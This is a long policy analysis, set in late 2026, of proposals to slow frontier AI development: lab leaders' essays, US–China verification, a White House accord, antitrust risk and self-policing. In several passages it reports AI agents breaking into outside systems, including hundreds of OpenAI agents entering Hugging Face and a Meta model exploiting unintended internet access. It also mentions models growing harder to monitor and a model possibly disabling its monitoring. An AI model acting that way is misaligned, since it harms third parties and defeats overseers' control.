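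The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July had differing views on pacing, so they agreed on less than their number suggests. The Decoder collected some of their comments in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would prefer that the labs voluntarily design the tools for pacing before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he thinks a plan is better than panic in a crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic later backed the statement as companies, according to Notebookcheck.

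Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has sped up its own development since about the summer. The second is the Hugging Face breach. An investigation by METR found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Amodei thinks that if researchers spent an extra year or two on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

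The essay's plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help to do this because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

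Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Those promises of access were the only part of the plan that anyone adopted immediately.

On November 22, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a more specific deal. Developers would agree on a first limit to capability and on what they must achieve before crossing it. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Pachocki's example of an achievement is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Pachocki thinks the deal is urgent because AI could produce many advances in basic training methods in quick succession as early as 2027, and safety research probably wouldn't keep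 up.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start. The essay forecasts a range of scores at which new capabilities might appear, but Exame warns against reading that range as the proposed ceiling. A day later, Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) found no signed agreement and no public reply from another lab.

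Altman and Brockman followed on November 30 with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes two principles for shared standards. The first is to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman would keep them even for a perfectly aligned AI, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The second is to require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The test for the first threshold should be monitorability, meaning how well people can still tell what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have improved.

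The essay also says that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, like Heron's developer in the table. Its example is from September, when OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, at what the essay calls "a real competitive cost". It doesn't quantify that cost or say how long the pause lasted. The Indian Express had reported a pause of a little over two weeks before the release of GPT-6 Astra, and said that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-September.

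Actions like these are better evidence than the essays. A company would praise shared standards in either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, but it would have little reason to pause alone in either. OpenAI's pause, like Anthropic's six-week delay, suggests that a company loses less by being careful alone than the table assumes. But OpenAI had just suffered a very public security failure and had other reasons to stop.

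None of these essays commits a company to stop at any level of capability. Amodei's second essay, published the same day as Altman and Brockman's, proposes that an agency such as CAISI block models that pass capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that the essay gives no values for those thresholds. The two leading US labs now want much the same structure, but neither has proposed specific numbers for it.

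### Four routes between governments

The most demanding route is a treaty under which countries accept limits and let inspectors check compliance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2026) expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, and it supports an international ban. In November 2025, its governance team proposed an agreement that might postpone superintelligence for decades. The magazine Persuasion has also published an argument for a global moratorium, on the grounds that testing models before release and controlling exports fall far short of the threat. But Amodei calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", Common Dreams reports.

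Red lines are a more limited option, in which governments would agree that nobody may do certain things, such as let an AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, and would leave the rest of AI development alone. They are easier to accept because a country that never planned to cross a red line gives nothing up. But many red lines forbid a use or a behavior, and an inspector may find no evidence of a violation until it has happened.

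A technical standards body would write common tests and leave each government to decide whether to make them binding. Banking has worked this way since 1988, when the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators, published common capital rules that its members then put into national law without a treaty. AI could use a similar arrangement, because nine of the twelve leading AI companies set thresholds for when a model needs extra caution but have no common benchmark, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). Creating such a body is probably the fastest route to shared standards, though a country that disliked a standard could decline to adopt it.

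A US-China understanding would include fewer countries but cover most of the world's AI computing capacity. The Korea Times puts the US share at roughly 75% and China's at 15%. It also cites a precedent from November 2024, when the two governments agreed that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons. That agreement did not provide for inspections or require either country to stop building anything.

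### What governments and campaigns have committed to

The US and China have started talking about AI, but they have not agreed on a limit. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel would not slow AI development in either country, but it could help in an emergency, when each side might mistake an escaped AI for a deliberate attack.

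Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Both statements appear in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. None of these statements contains a commitment specific enough for an inspector to check. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare ways of verifying them.

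The United Nations has created forums for discussing AI, but they do not require any country to change its laws. In August 2025 the General Assembly established a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose meetings were scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The panel summarizes evidence without telling governments what to do, and its mandate excludes military AI.

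Public campaigns have asked for much more. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025 with the support of more than 200 prominent people, urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, no such agreement is in sight. A month after the Call, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Neither document binds its signatories or any government, but they show politicians that a ban has supporters. The Sanders-Casar bill would write a ban into US law.

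One signatory of the Statement later proposed, in Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, that the US and China limit the gigawatts of data centers that each may add. The piece argues that recursive self-improvement depends on adding enormous amounts of capacity, so even a crude cap would cause a significant delay.

### What nuclear inspectors can count

An IAEA for AI would need something to count. Nuclear inspectors count fissile material, the uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for one bomb, and its inspectors weigh and seal declared stocks to make sure that this much has not gone missing. The main Cold War agreements also depended on things that other countries could check.

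| Agreement | What it limited | How others could check | Time to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Military use of civilian nuclear material | Inspectors measure declared stocks | 3.5 years, from Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to 1957 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Instruments detect them from abroad | Nearly 5 years, 1958 to 1963 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Spread of nuclear weapons to more countries | IAEA inspections | About 6.5 years, from a 1961 UN resolution to signing in 1968 |
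| SALT I | Missile launchers | Satellites count them | 2.5 years, 1969 to 1972 |

The test ban left underground tests legal because other countries could not reliably detect them. The New Indian Express uses this history to argue against Amodei, who offers SALT as a model for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Satellites can count missile launchers, but nobody can measure the rate of self-improvement from outside, because a data center training a successor model looks much the same as one answering users' questions.

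That is a strong argument against an international speed limit but a weaker one against a limit on equipment. A large data center is hard to hide because of its size and its demand for electricity, and few companies can make the most advanced chips. Persuasion's article argues that advanced AI depends on a large industrial process that inspectors could trace much as they trace the making of nuclear weapons. A cap on gigawatts would resemble SALT in this respect.

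Equipment is a worse guide to danger in AI, however. A bomb needs about as much plutonium today as it did in 1970, whereas the computing needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks such efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration. If the computing needed for a dangerous model halved every year, a cap would also have to halve every year to keep such models out of reach. One reader argued in the comments at Persuasion that superintelligence will need only the right algorithm and roughly the computing power of today's data centers. Nobody has shown this or can yet rule it out, but if it is true, a cap on new construction is already too late.

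Even nuclear inspections can fail to detect a weapons program. Iraq ran one in secret in the 1980s while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites, and inspectors uncovered its full extent only after the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA then wrote stronger inspection rules, which it approved in 1997. AI inspectors would have the same trouble detecting undeclared data centers. At declared ones, they would need to learn what the chips were doing without seeing model weights or business secrets, which no government would want a rival to copy.

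The timetable is discouraging as well. SALT I was the quickest of the four, and a treaty begun today that took as long would be ready in mid-2029, which is too late if the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right. The most ambitious nuclear plan, a 1946 US proposal to put dangerous nuclear work everywhere under one international authority, failed because the Soviet Union refused it.

But negotiators spent most of those years disagreeing about what to ban and how to check it. The last round of test-ban talks, in Moscow in July 1963, took less than two weeks once both sides had given up on banning underground tests. It came nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, so the near-catastrophe probably helped. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) likewise begins a scenario for a US-China slowdown after a warning shot. A narrow deal on something countable could be quick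 if both leaders wanted one, but the nuclear record gives little reason to expect that they will before a scare.

### Whether China would comply

Many Americans reject shared standards mainly because of China. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* argues that AI emits no gas that satellites could detect and that inspectors could not police companies in a vast authoritarian country, so an agreement with China would be unverifiable and would slow only the US. The Dossier says this happened with the Paris climate agreement, under which the US promised quick cuts while China's emissions could keep rising until about 2030. A country that is behind also has more to gain from cheating, because its rival's pause is its best chance to catch up.

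The comparison to the Paris climate agreement works less well than The Dossier suggests. Each country set its own target and faced no penalty for missing it, so the agreement shows the weakness of promises without consequences. The US has also left it twice, so Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask whether the next president would honor a deal on AI.

The Dossier's argument about verification holds for some agreements but not others. China could probably hide a new training method or a modest training run, but it would have much more trouble hiding many gigawatts of new data centers. The US could also slow down only while its checks showed that China was doing the same. That would limit its losses to whatever China gained before the US noticed a violation, so the speed of detection would matter as much as its likelihood.

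Amodei believes that the US can delay somewhat without any deal. Amodei estimates that China is six to 12 months behind at most, so a shorter American delay would shrink the lead without ending it. Two of the proposed 90-day waits would take six months at most, and probably much less. But Amodei thinks a delay of a year or two would greatly reduce the danger, and that is longer than the lead. The US could not delay that long and stay ahead unless China slowed down too.

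This helps to explain why Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote access to data centers, which would widen the lead and allow more time. But the same measures make an agreement harder. Alberto reports that China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and would use the threat of throttling as leverage for a deal that slows both countries.

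The preprint that The New Indian Express describes suggests the opposite. In its model, a country that is behind stops racing when it comes to believe a catastrophe would be worse than it had thought, and cutting its chip supply does not have that effect. If the model is right, showing Beijing what happened at Hugging Face might slow China more than another round of export controls would. The New Indian Express complains that Amodei's essay gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with China. The two approaches could conflict, because Chinese officials may doubt a warning about AI from a government that is also trying to hold their AI back.

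American restraint might also slow China directly. Chinese developers train some of their models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a practice called distillation, so they would have less to learn from if American progress slowed. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that an unnamed US official sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, a US pause would shrink the lead by much less than the simple arithmetic implies.

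Some standards would be useful almost regardless of what China does. The most capable models are American, as is the lab whose agents broke into Hugging Face. Better containment during tests would protect Americans from American models even if China did not adopt it, and would take far less time than a year-long pause. Competition with China is therefore a much stronger argument against a long slowdown than against basic safety rules.

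A trial could settle the technical part of the dispute. The US and China could each let joint inspectors into one data center. The host would try to disguise a large training run as ordinary use, and the inspectors would try to detect it without seeing the model's weights. If the inspectors usually failed, governments could verify little beyond a cap on chips or power, and The Dossier would be right about anything more ambitious. China's willingness to accept limits is harder to test. The talks in Shenzhen did not test it because neither government had to give anything up. The US could test it better by publicly offering equal limits on new data centers, particularly if it also offered to relax some chip controls in return for inspections.

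## The case for company self-policing, or for waiting

Laws and treaties take months or years, while a company can change its own safety rules in days. President Trump and his advisers conclude that companies should handle safety themselves, under existing laws. Other skeptics think Congress may eventually need to legislate but doesn't yet know enough to write a good law. Both groups would oppose the same bills, but their arguments need separate answers.

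### Why Trump, Johnson and Sacks prefer self-policing

Trump worries most about losing the American lead over China. In May 2026 he scrapped a draft order on reviewing new models because he feared it would endanger that lead, according to Straight Arrow News' *New executive order asks AI companies to share models with Trump admin*. He prefers "tremendous self-policing", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson described the accord that followed as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments by the industry, according to NDTV Profit (2026).

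David Sacks, Trump's AI czar until March, has a more developed argument, that safety rules mostly help incumbents and officials. In October 2025 he claimed that Anthropic was stirring up fear of AI to get rules that would favor it, a tactic he called "regulatory capture", according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026). A year later he predicted that Democrats would create a federal AI department that had to approve every frontier model, and that its staff would hold up releases until companies suppressed whatever the government considered misinformation. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) quotes his forecast of "a surveillance and censorship state".

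Other officials say the law already covers the problem. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, considers existing laws "more than sufficient" for AI labs (Infobae, *El Pentágono dará a conocer qué leyes rigen a los laboratorios*, 2026). In early November he promised to list them publicly within two weeks. He warned that without such a framework, "535 legislators" might write a rule that "could kill the industry" (Reuters, *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, points to product liability. He also wants the government to check what companies report, and told CNBC that officials wouldn't "sit around and wait for the companies" (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*).

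Self-policing has real advantages. Heron's developer knows the model better than any official does, and could add a new test the week it noticed a new danger. It also has money at stake, since a model that breaks into customers' networks would drive customers away. And promises from only half a dozen companies could cover nearly all American frontier development without a new agency.

Sacks's warning about censorship is harder to assess. Officials who can delay a valuable product can ask for favors in return, whatever reasons the law allows for a delay. How much room they have to do this depends on what the statute lets them consider. The FRONTIER Act's narrow emergency orders, for example, would give them much less room than a general power to approve releases. Officials can also apply the same pressure without a statute, and recent events suggest that they have.

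### What the six companies signed

The White House accord of September 29 is one page long. The signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which also develops frontier models, did not sign.

The accord has four layers of control. If Heron's developer followed it, the company would first monitor Heron during training and use for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to enter computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team would check that this monitoring worked and fix any faults. An independent outside auditor would assess the same controls. An independent committee of the company's board would receive reports from the team and the auditor and make sure somebody dealt with the problems.

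Each layer is meant to catch failures in the one before it, but all four depend on the company. NDTV Profit notes that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Heron's developer could hire a lenient auditor, limit the audit to a few easy questions, and release Heron even if the auditor objected.

Internal warnings are also easy to ignore. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team like the accord's might have given the same warnings and been dismissed too. The accord's board committee is meant to address this problem, and it could do so well if its members are willing to overrule the chief executive.

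Outside auditors make mistakes too. A contractor called Irregular misconfigured a cybersecurity test and gave a Meta model unintended internet access, and the model then broke into another company's systems, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). Sacks has gone further and dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience" (quoted in Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). Trump's endorsement of auditors was therefore a change of position for his administration.

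The accord leaves room for a law, stating that "it may make sense to codify" the steps. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds that this would happen only "over time", and the signing did not settle how soon. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump.

### The SI Force and its deadlines

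Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force (SI Force) to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. His deputies are Michael, Kupor and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report is due around February 1, 2027, four weeks after the current Congress ends.

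CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that members of the SI Force and the signatories agreed on when they met on December 3. By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By January 31 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

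These dates make the accord more concrete, and three months from signing to hiring an auditor is much faster than the FRONTIER Act's timetable. But the companies must hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards, which each company writes for itself. An auditor who starts on January 1 may have little to audit against. The government could easily fix this by publishing one set of minimum standards for all six companies.

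### What the administration expects before a release

No company formally needs approval to release a model. The order Trump signed on June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework. A developer could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

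Ten days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it shut off both models for everyone. Freedom Bunker reports that the company says it had about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics. Michael later said the controls came two hours after Anthropic refused to withdraw a model whose safeguards the government said had been broken. Infobae notes that nobody has independently confirmed that account. Access returned after weeks of negotiation.

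Next, in late June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI launched the limited version on June 26. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had given it the "green light" for a broad launch (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026).

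In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which companies could have early access to new models. In the same report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the government approves releases. Reporter.gr's fuller account, *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, quotes the official as saying that cooperation was voluntary and that companies still chose when and how widely to release. Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic in June, responded to the progress of the Chinese developer Moonshot AI by warning that too much bureaucracy could make the US lose its lead.

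The administration finished its framework in early August and showed it to the companies but not the public. Nolan pieced together some of the contents from sources and press reports. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, though it doesn't clearly define either condition. Companies are to submit models that are nearly ready for launch and hold them in high-security environments for up to 30 days while officials from several agencies test them. Even the developer's staff would have limited access during that time. Models with openly published weights appear to be exempt, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington. The administration still hadn't published the framework in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

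So the administration seems to expect a leading developer to submit a new model about a month before release, accept some official control over early access, and wait if asked. Michael has threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

Critics with very different politics call this licensing. The progressive Center for American Progress says the system is voluntary "in name only". Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, calls it a "de facto licensing regime", and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made the same argument in June. They are probably right about the most capable models, because a company that saw Anthropic lose two products in an afternoon would hardly feel free to refuse.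 However, the best-documented cases all come from one summer and involve only two companies.

### What is legally binding

| Measure | What it asks of a developer | Binding on the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Four layers of control | No |
| December 3 milestones | Auditor and internal team by December 31; minimum standards by January 31 | No |
| June executive order | Optional government access for up to 30 days | No; it directs federal agencies |
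| August review framework | Reportedly, submission of nearly finished models | No, according to officials |
| Export controls | Limits on who may use a named model | Yes |
| Consumer protection and liability law | No deceiving customers; payment for some harms | Yes, but mostly after the fact |

Eastland reports that the accord has no legal weight, although Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. A court could not order Heron's developer to hire an auditor just because its chief executive signed the accord.

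A broken promise can still have legal consequences if it misleads customers. Federal law bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC has long used that ban against companies that broke their published privacy promises. If Heron's developer advertised that an independent auditor had approved Heron's controls when none had, the FTC could sue. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the agency is already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. But a company that made no specific claims, or announced that it was dropping the audits, would be much harder to sue.

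Export controls, the binding measure, are not tied to the accord's four layers. Heron's developer could complete every step and still lose access to its market overnight, or skip them all and get no response from the government. The libertarian Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that no particular agency judges whether companies have kept their commitments and that no threshold defines a failure. The think tank also worries that officials could use such loosely defined powers to punish a company for models they consider "too woke". They would need no new law to do this, and it is close to the abuse Sacks fears from Democrats.

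### Why slowing down together is legally risky

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Suppose Heron's developer and its main rival agree to delay their next models by six months. Their customers keep paying the same price for older products, and neither company has to worry that the other will offer something better. Economically, this resembles a cartel that limits output. Customers who sue and win can collect three times their losses.

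Good intentions are a weak defense against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding by its members. The society had argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, but the Court held that antitrust law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. Judges have reason to be suspicious, because companies can use safety as an excuse. Ferguson has warned about AI companies that use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competition.

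Each company is free to slow down on its own, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in 2026. Competitors can usually share information about a security flaw or write a common test, as long as they don't use the meetings to fix prices or exclude rivals. Agreeing on when to release a model or how capable it may be carries more legal risk than sharing methods.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman thought safety work need not wait for one (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Altman is right about much ordinary cooperation, such as comparing ways to contain a model during tests. Amodei's caution about antitrust makes more sense for a joint delay or a shared limit on capability, like the one OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November.

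Chatbot subscribers filed the lawsuit in that headline against the four companies on September 18. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The case looks hard to win on those facts alone, because several executives can say the same thing without having agreed to act on it, and courts generally protect competitors who jointly ask the government for a law. But even a weak lawsuit is expensive, and it gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing anything that might look like a deal.

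The accord may add to the risk, because the signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust concerns. Trump's signature offers little protection, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials knew of it and tacitly approved it.

If an antitrust waiver covered "safety" in general, companies could use it to delay products or keep out newcomers. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help with shared tests and incident reports. It would do less for a joint delay, because private customers could still sue even if regulators promised not to.

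Antitrust law is a serious problem for self-policing, because the mutual promise that would reassure a cautious company is the kind of agreement that carries the most legal risk. Companies can police themselves individually without a statute, but they probably need the government's help to do so as a group.

### How earlier promises have fared

The usual objection to self-policing is that a company can abandon a voluntary commitment once keeping it becomes expensive. The accord is not the first agreement of its kind, so there is some history to test this against. In 2023 President Biden obtained commitments from 15 companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect model weights from theft and report publicly on what their models could do.

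In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies only on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had kept its promise. Its security may still have been good, since companies have good reasons to keep the details private.

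Companies have also written exceptions into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, though it would have to say so publicly. In February 2026 Anthropic abandoned its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Competition was one of its reasons, according to TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Anthropic had made one of the industry's strictest promises and built much of its reputation on safety, so its reversal is the clearest evidence that competition weakens voluntary commitments.

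Companies have sometimes policed themselves well. Several labs disclosed break-ins by their own models when they might have kept quiet, and Anthropic and OpenAI both lost time in a close race by pausing. Companies seem to keep promises fairly well when doing so is easy or when the public is watching closely. The accord's main measures, hiring an auditor and forming a board committee, are easy to carry out, but acting on an auditor's bad report just before a major launch would be much harder.

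Company disclosure also has limits. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, says companies' voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and wants a law requiring them to report incidents. OpenAI took about a week to notice the Hugging Face break-in, which partly supports this, but a reporting law would not have helped it notice sooner. Arnold also wants the government to be able to investigate serious incidents and see how companies use unreleased models internally, which might have helped.

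The government is poorly equipped to check the new promises. CAISI, the agency the companies agreed to share information with under Biden, has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Kupor's promise to verify the companies' work will mean little unless CAISI or another agency gets the staff to do it.

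The accord's first year could settle much of this argument. If the companies name their auditors, publish what the auditors examined and delay a launch because of a bad audit while a rival goes ahead, self-policing will have passed a hard test. If every audit is favorable and secret, there will be very little evidence that the accord works. The worst sign would be a company releasing a model over its auditor's objection and citing competitive pressure as the reason.

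### Studying AI before regulating it

Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican who objected on the Senate floor to AI safety legislation, wants Congress to study the subject first. One can hold this view without trusting the companies. AI is changing quickly, Congress has little experience with it, and a bad law is hard to repeal once agencies and companies have organized around it. Congress might also target the wrong danger. If it had written a law in 2023, it would probably have focused more on chatbots that explain how to make weapons than on hundreds of agents coordinating a break-in. A year of hearings and testing could prevent some serious mistakes.

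Whether Congress should study the problem for a year before legislating depends on how much harm a regulator would prevent in that year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that studying first would produce a law worth $20 billion more to the country, and that a working regulator would cut the annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point. Waiting a year then adds $10 billion in expected harm, which is less than the study is worth, so Congress should study first. If the regulator would cut the chance by three points, waiting adds $30 billion in expected harm and Congress should act now.

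Because of the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay, studying for a year first and signing it in April 2028 instead of April 2027 would postpone most of its protection from October 2028 to October 2029. The harm from waiting is therefore whatever goes wrong between those two dates, when models will be far more capable than they are now. People who judge that harm by today's incidents will underestimate it if progress continues, and badly so if the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right.

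Study also requires information, much of which is now secret. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, the administration has not released its review framework, and companies decide what to disclose about their own models. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but these are slow and work best when investigators already know what to ask for. A law that required incident reports and gave researchers protected access to models would make the study much better. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill takes roughly this approach, with testing first and a permanent system later, though its penalties and its ban on releasing untested models go well beyond study.

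Paul's position would be easier to evaluate if it included a deadline and a list of findings that would justify a law. Congress might agree to act, for example, if testers showed that a frontier model could disable its own monitoring, or if an AI agent caused more than a set amount of damage outside a test. Without such conditions, people can always treat new evidence as a reason for more study. If Congress committed to them, waiting a year could be a reasonable bet for someone who thinks the greatest dangers are still distant.

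### Preparing society instead of restricting models

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan have a different reason to be wary of strict limits on models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect AI's effects to arrive only as fast as people and organizations change, which is usually much slower than AI improves. They still call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. And they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and on open-ended ones.

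If they are right, society has time to adapt, and the best use of it is to reform institutions and build resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from harm. They call resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks. A hospital that patches its software quickly and keeps offline backups is safer from Heron, and also from foreign models and human hackers, which American licensing would not stop. Restrictions on models can even weaken resilience. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that keeping powerful AI in a few hands creates single points of failure and leaves defenders with weaker tools.

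This position still relies on governments rather than leaving AI to the companies. Governments would have to carry out most institutional reform, and resilience often needs public money because a small hospital cannot afford it alone. Bommasani was also a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which supported requirements for transparency, reporting of harmful incidents and whistleblower protection. Someone who holds this position could support much of the FRONTIER Act while opposing a pause or a license for every release.

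Part of Trump's June order fits the same approach. It created a clearinghouse in which government and industry find and fix software flaws together, and it told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools. Neither measure requires agreement about when superintelligence will arrive.

The main weakness is that slow adoption protects people only from harms that require adoption. A business may take years to reorganize around AI, but an attacker can use it without anyone's cooperation, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face without any institution having to change. Resilience is a strong answer to cyberattacks and fraud, but a much weaker one to the irreversible harms that worry Amodei, because there is no obvious way to recover from a permanent loss of human control.

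Researchers could test the idea, at least for cyberattacks, by measuring how long frontier models take to exploit a newly disclosed flaw and how long hospitals and utilities take to repair it. If repairs became faster than attacks, there would be less reason to restrict models for their hacking ability. If the gap kept growing despite the new clearinghouse, Congress would have good reason to stop waiting for defenders to catch up.

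## What happened to AI safety bills in Congress in 2026

By December 2026, Congress had not passed a safety law for frontier AI, although several bills had sponsors from both parties. Rand Paul was one of the few members who openly argued for waiting. The bills failed for different reasons.

### June and July: one draft, eight committees

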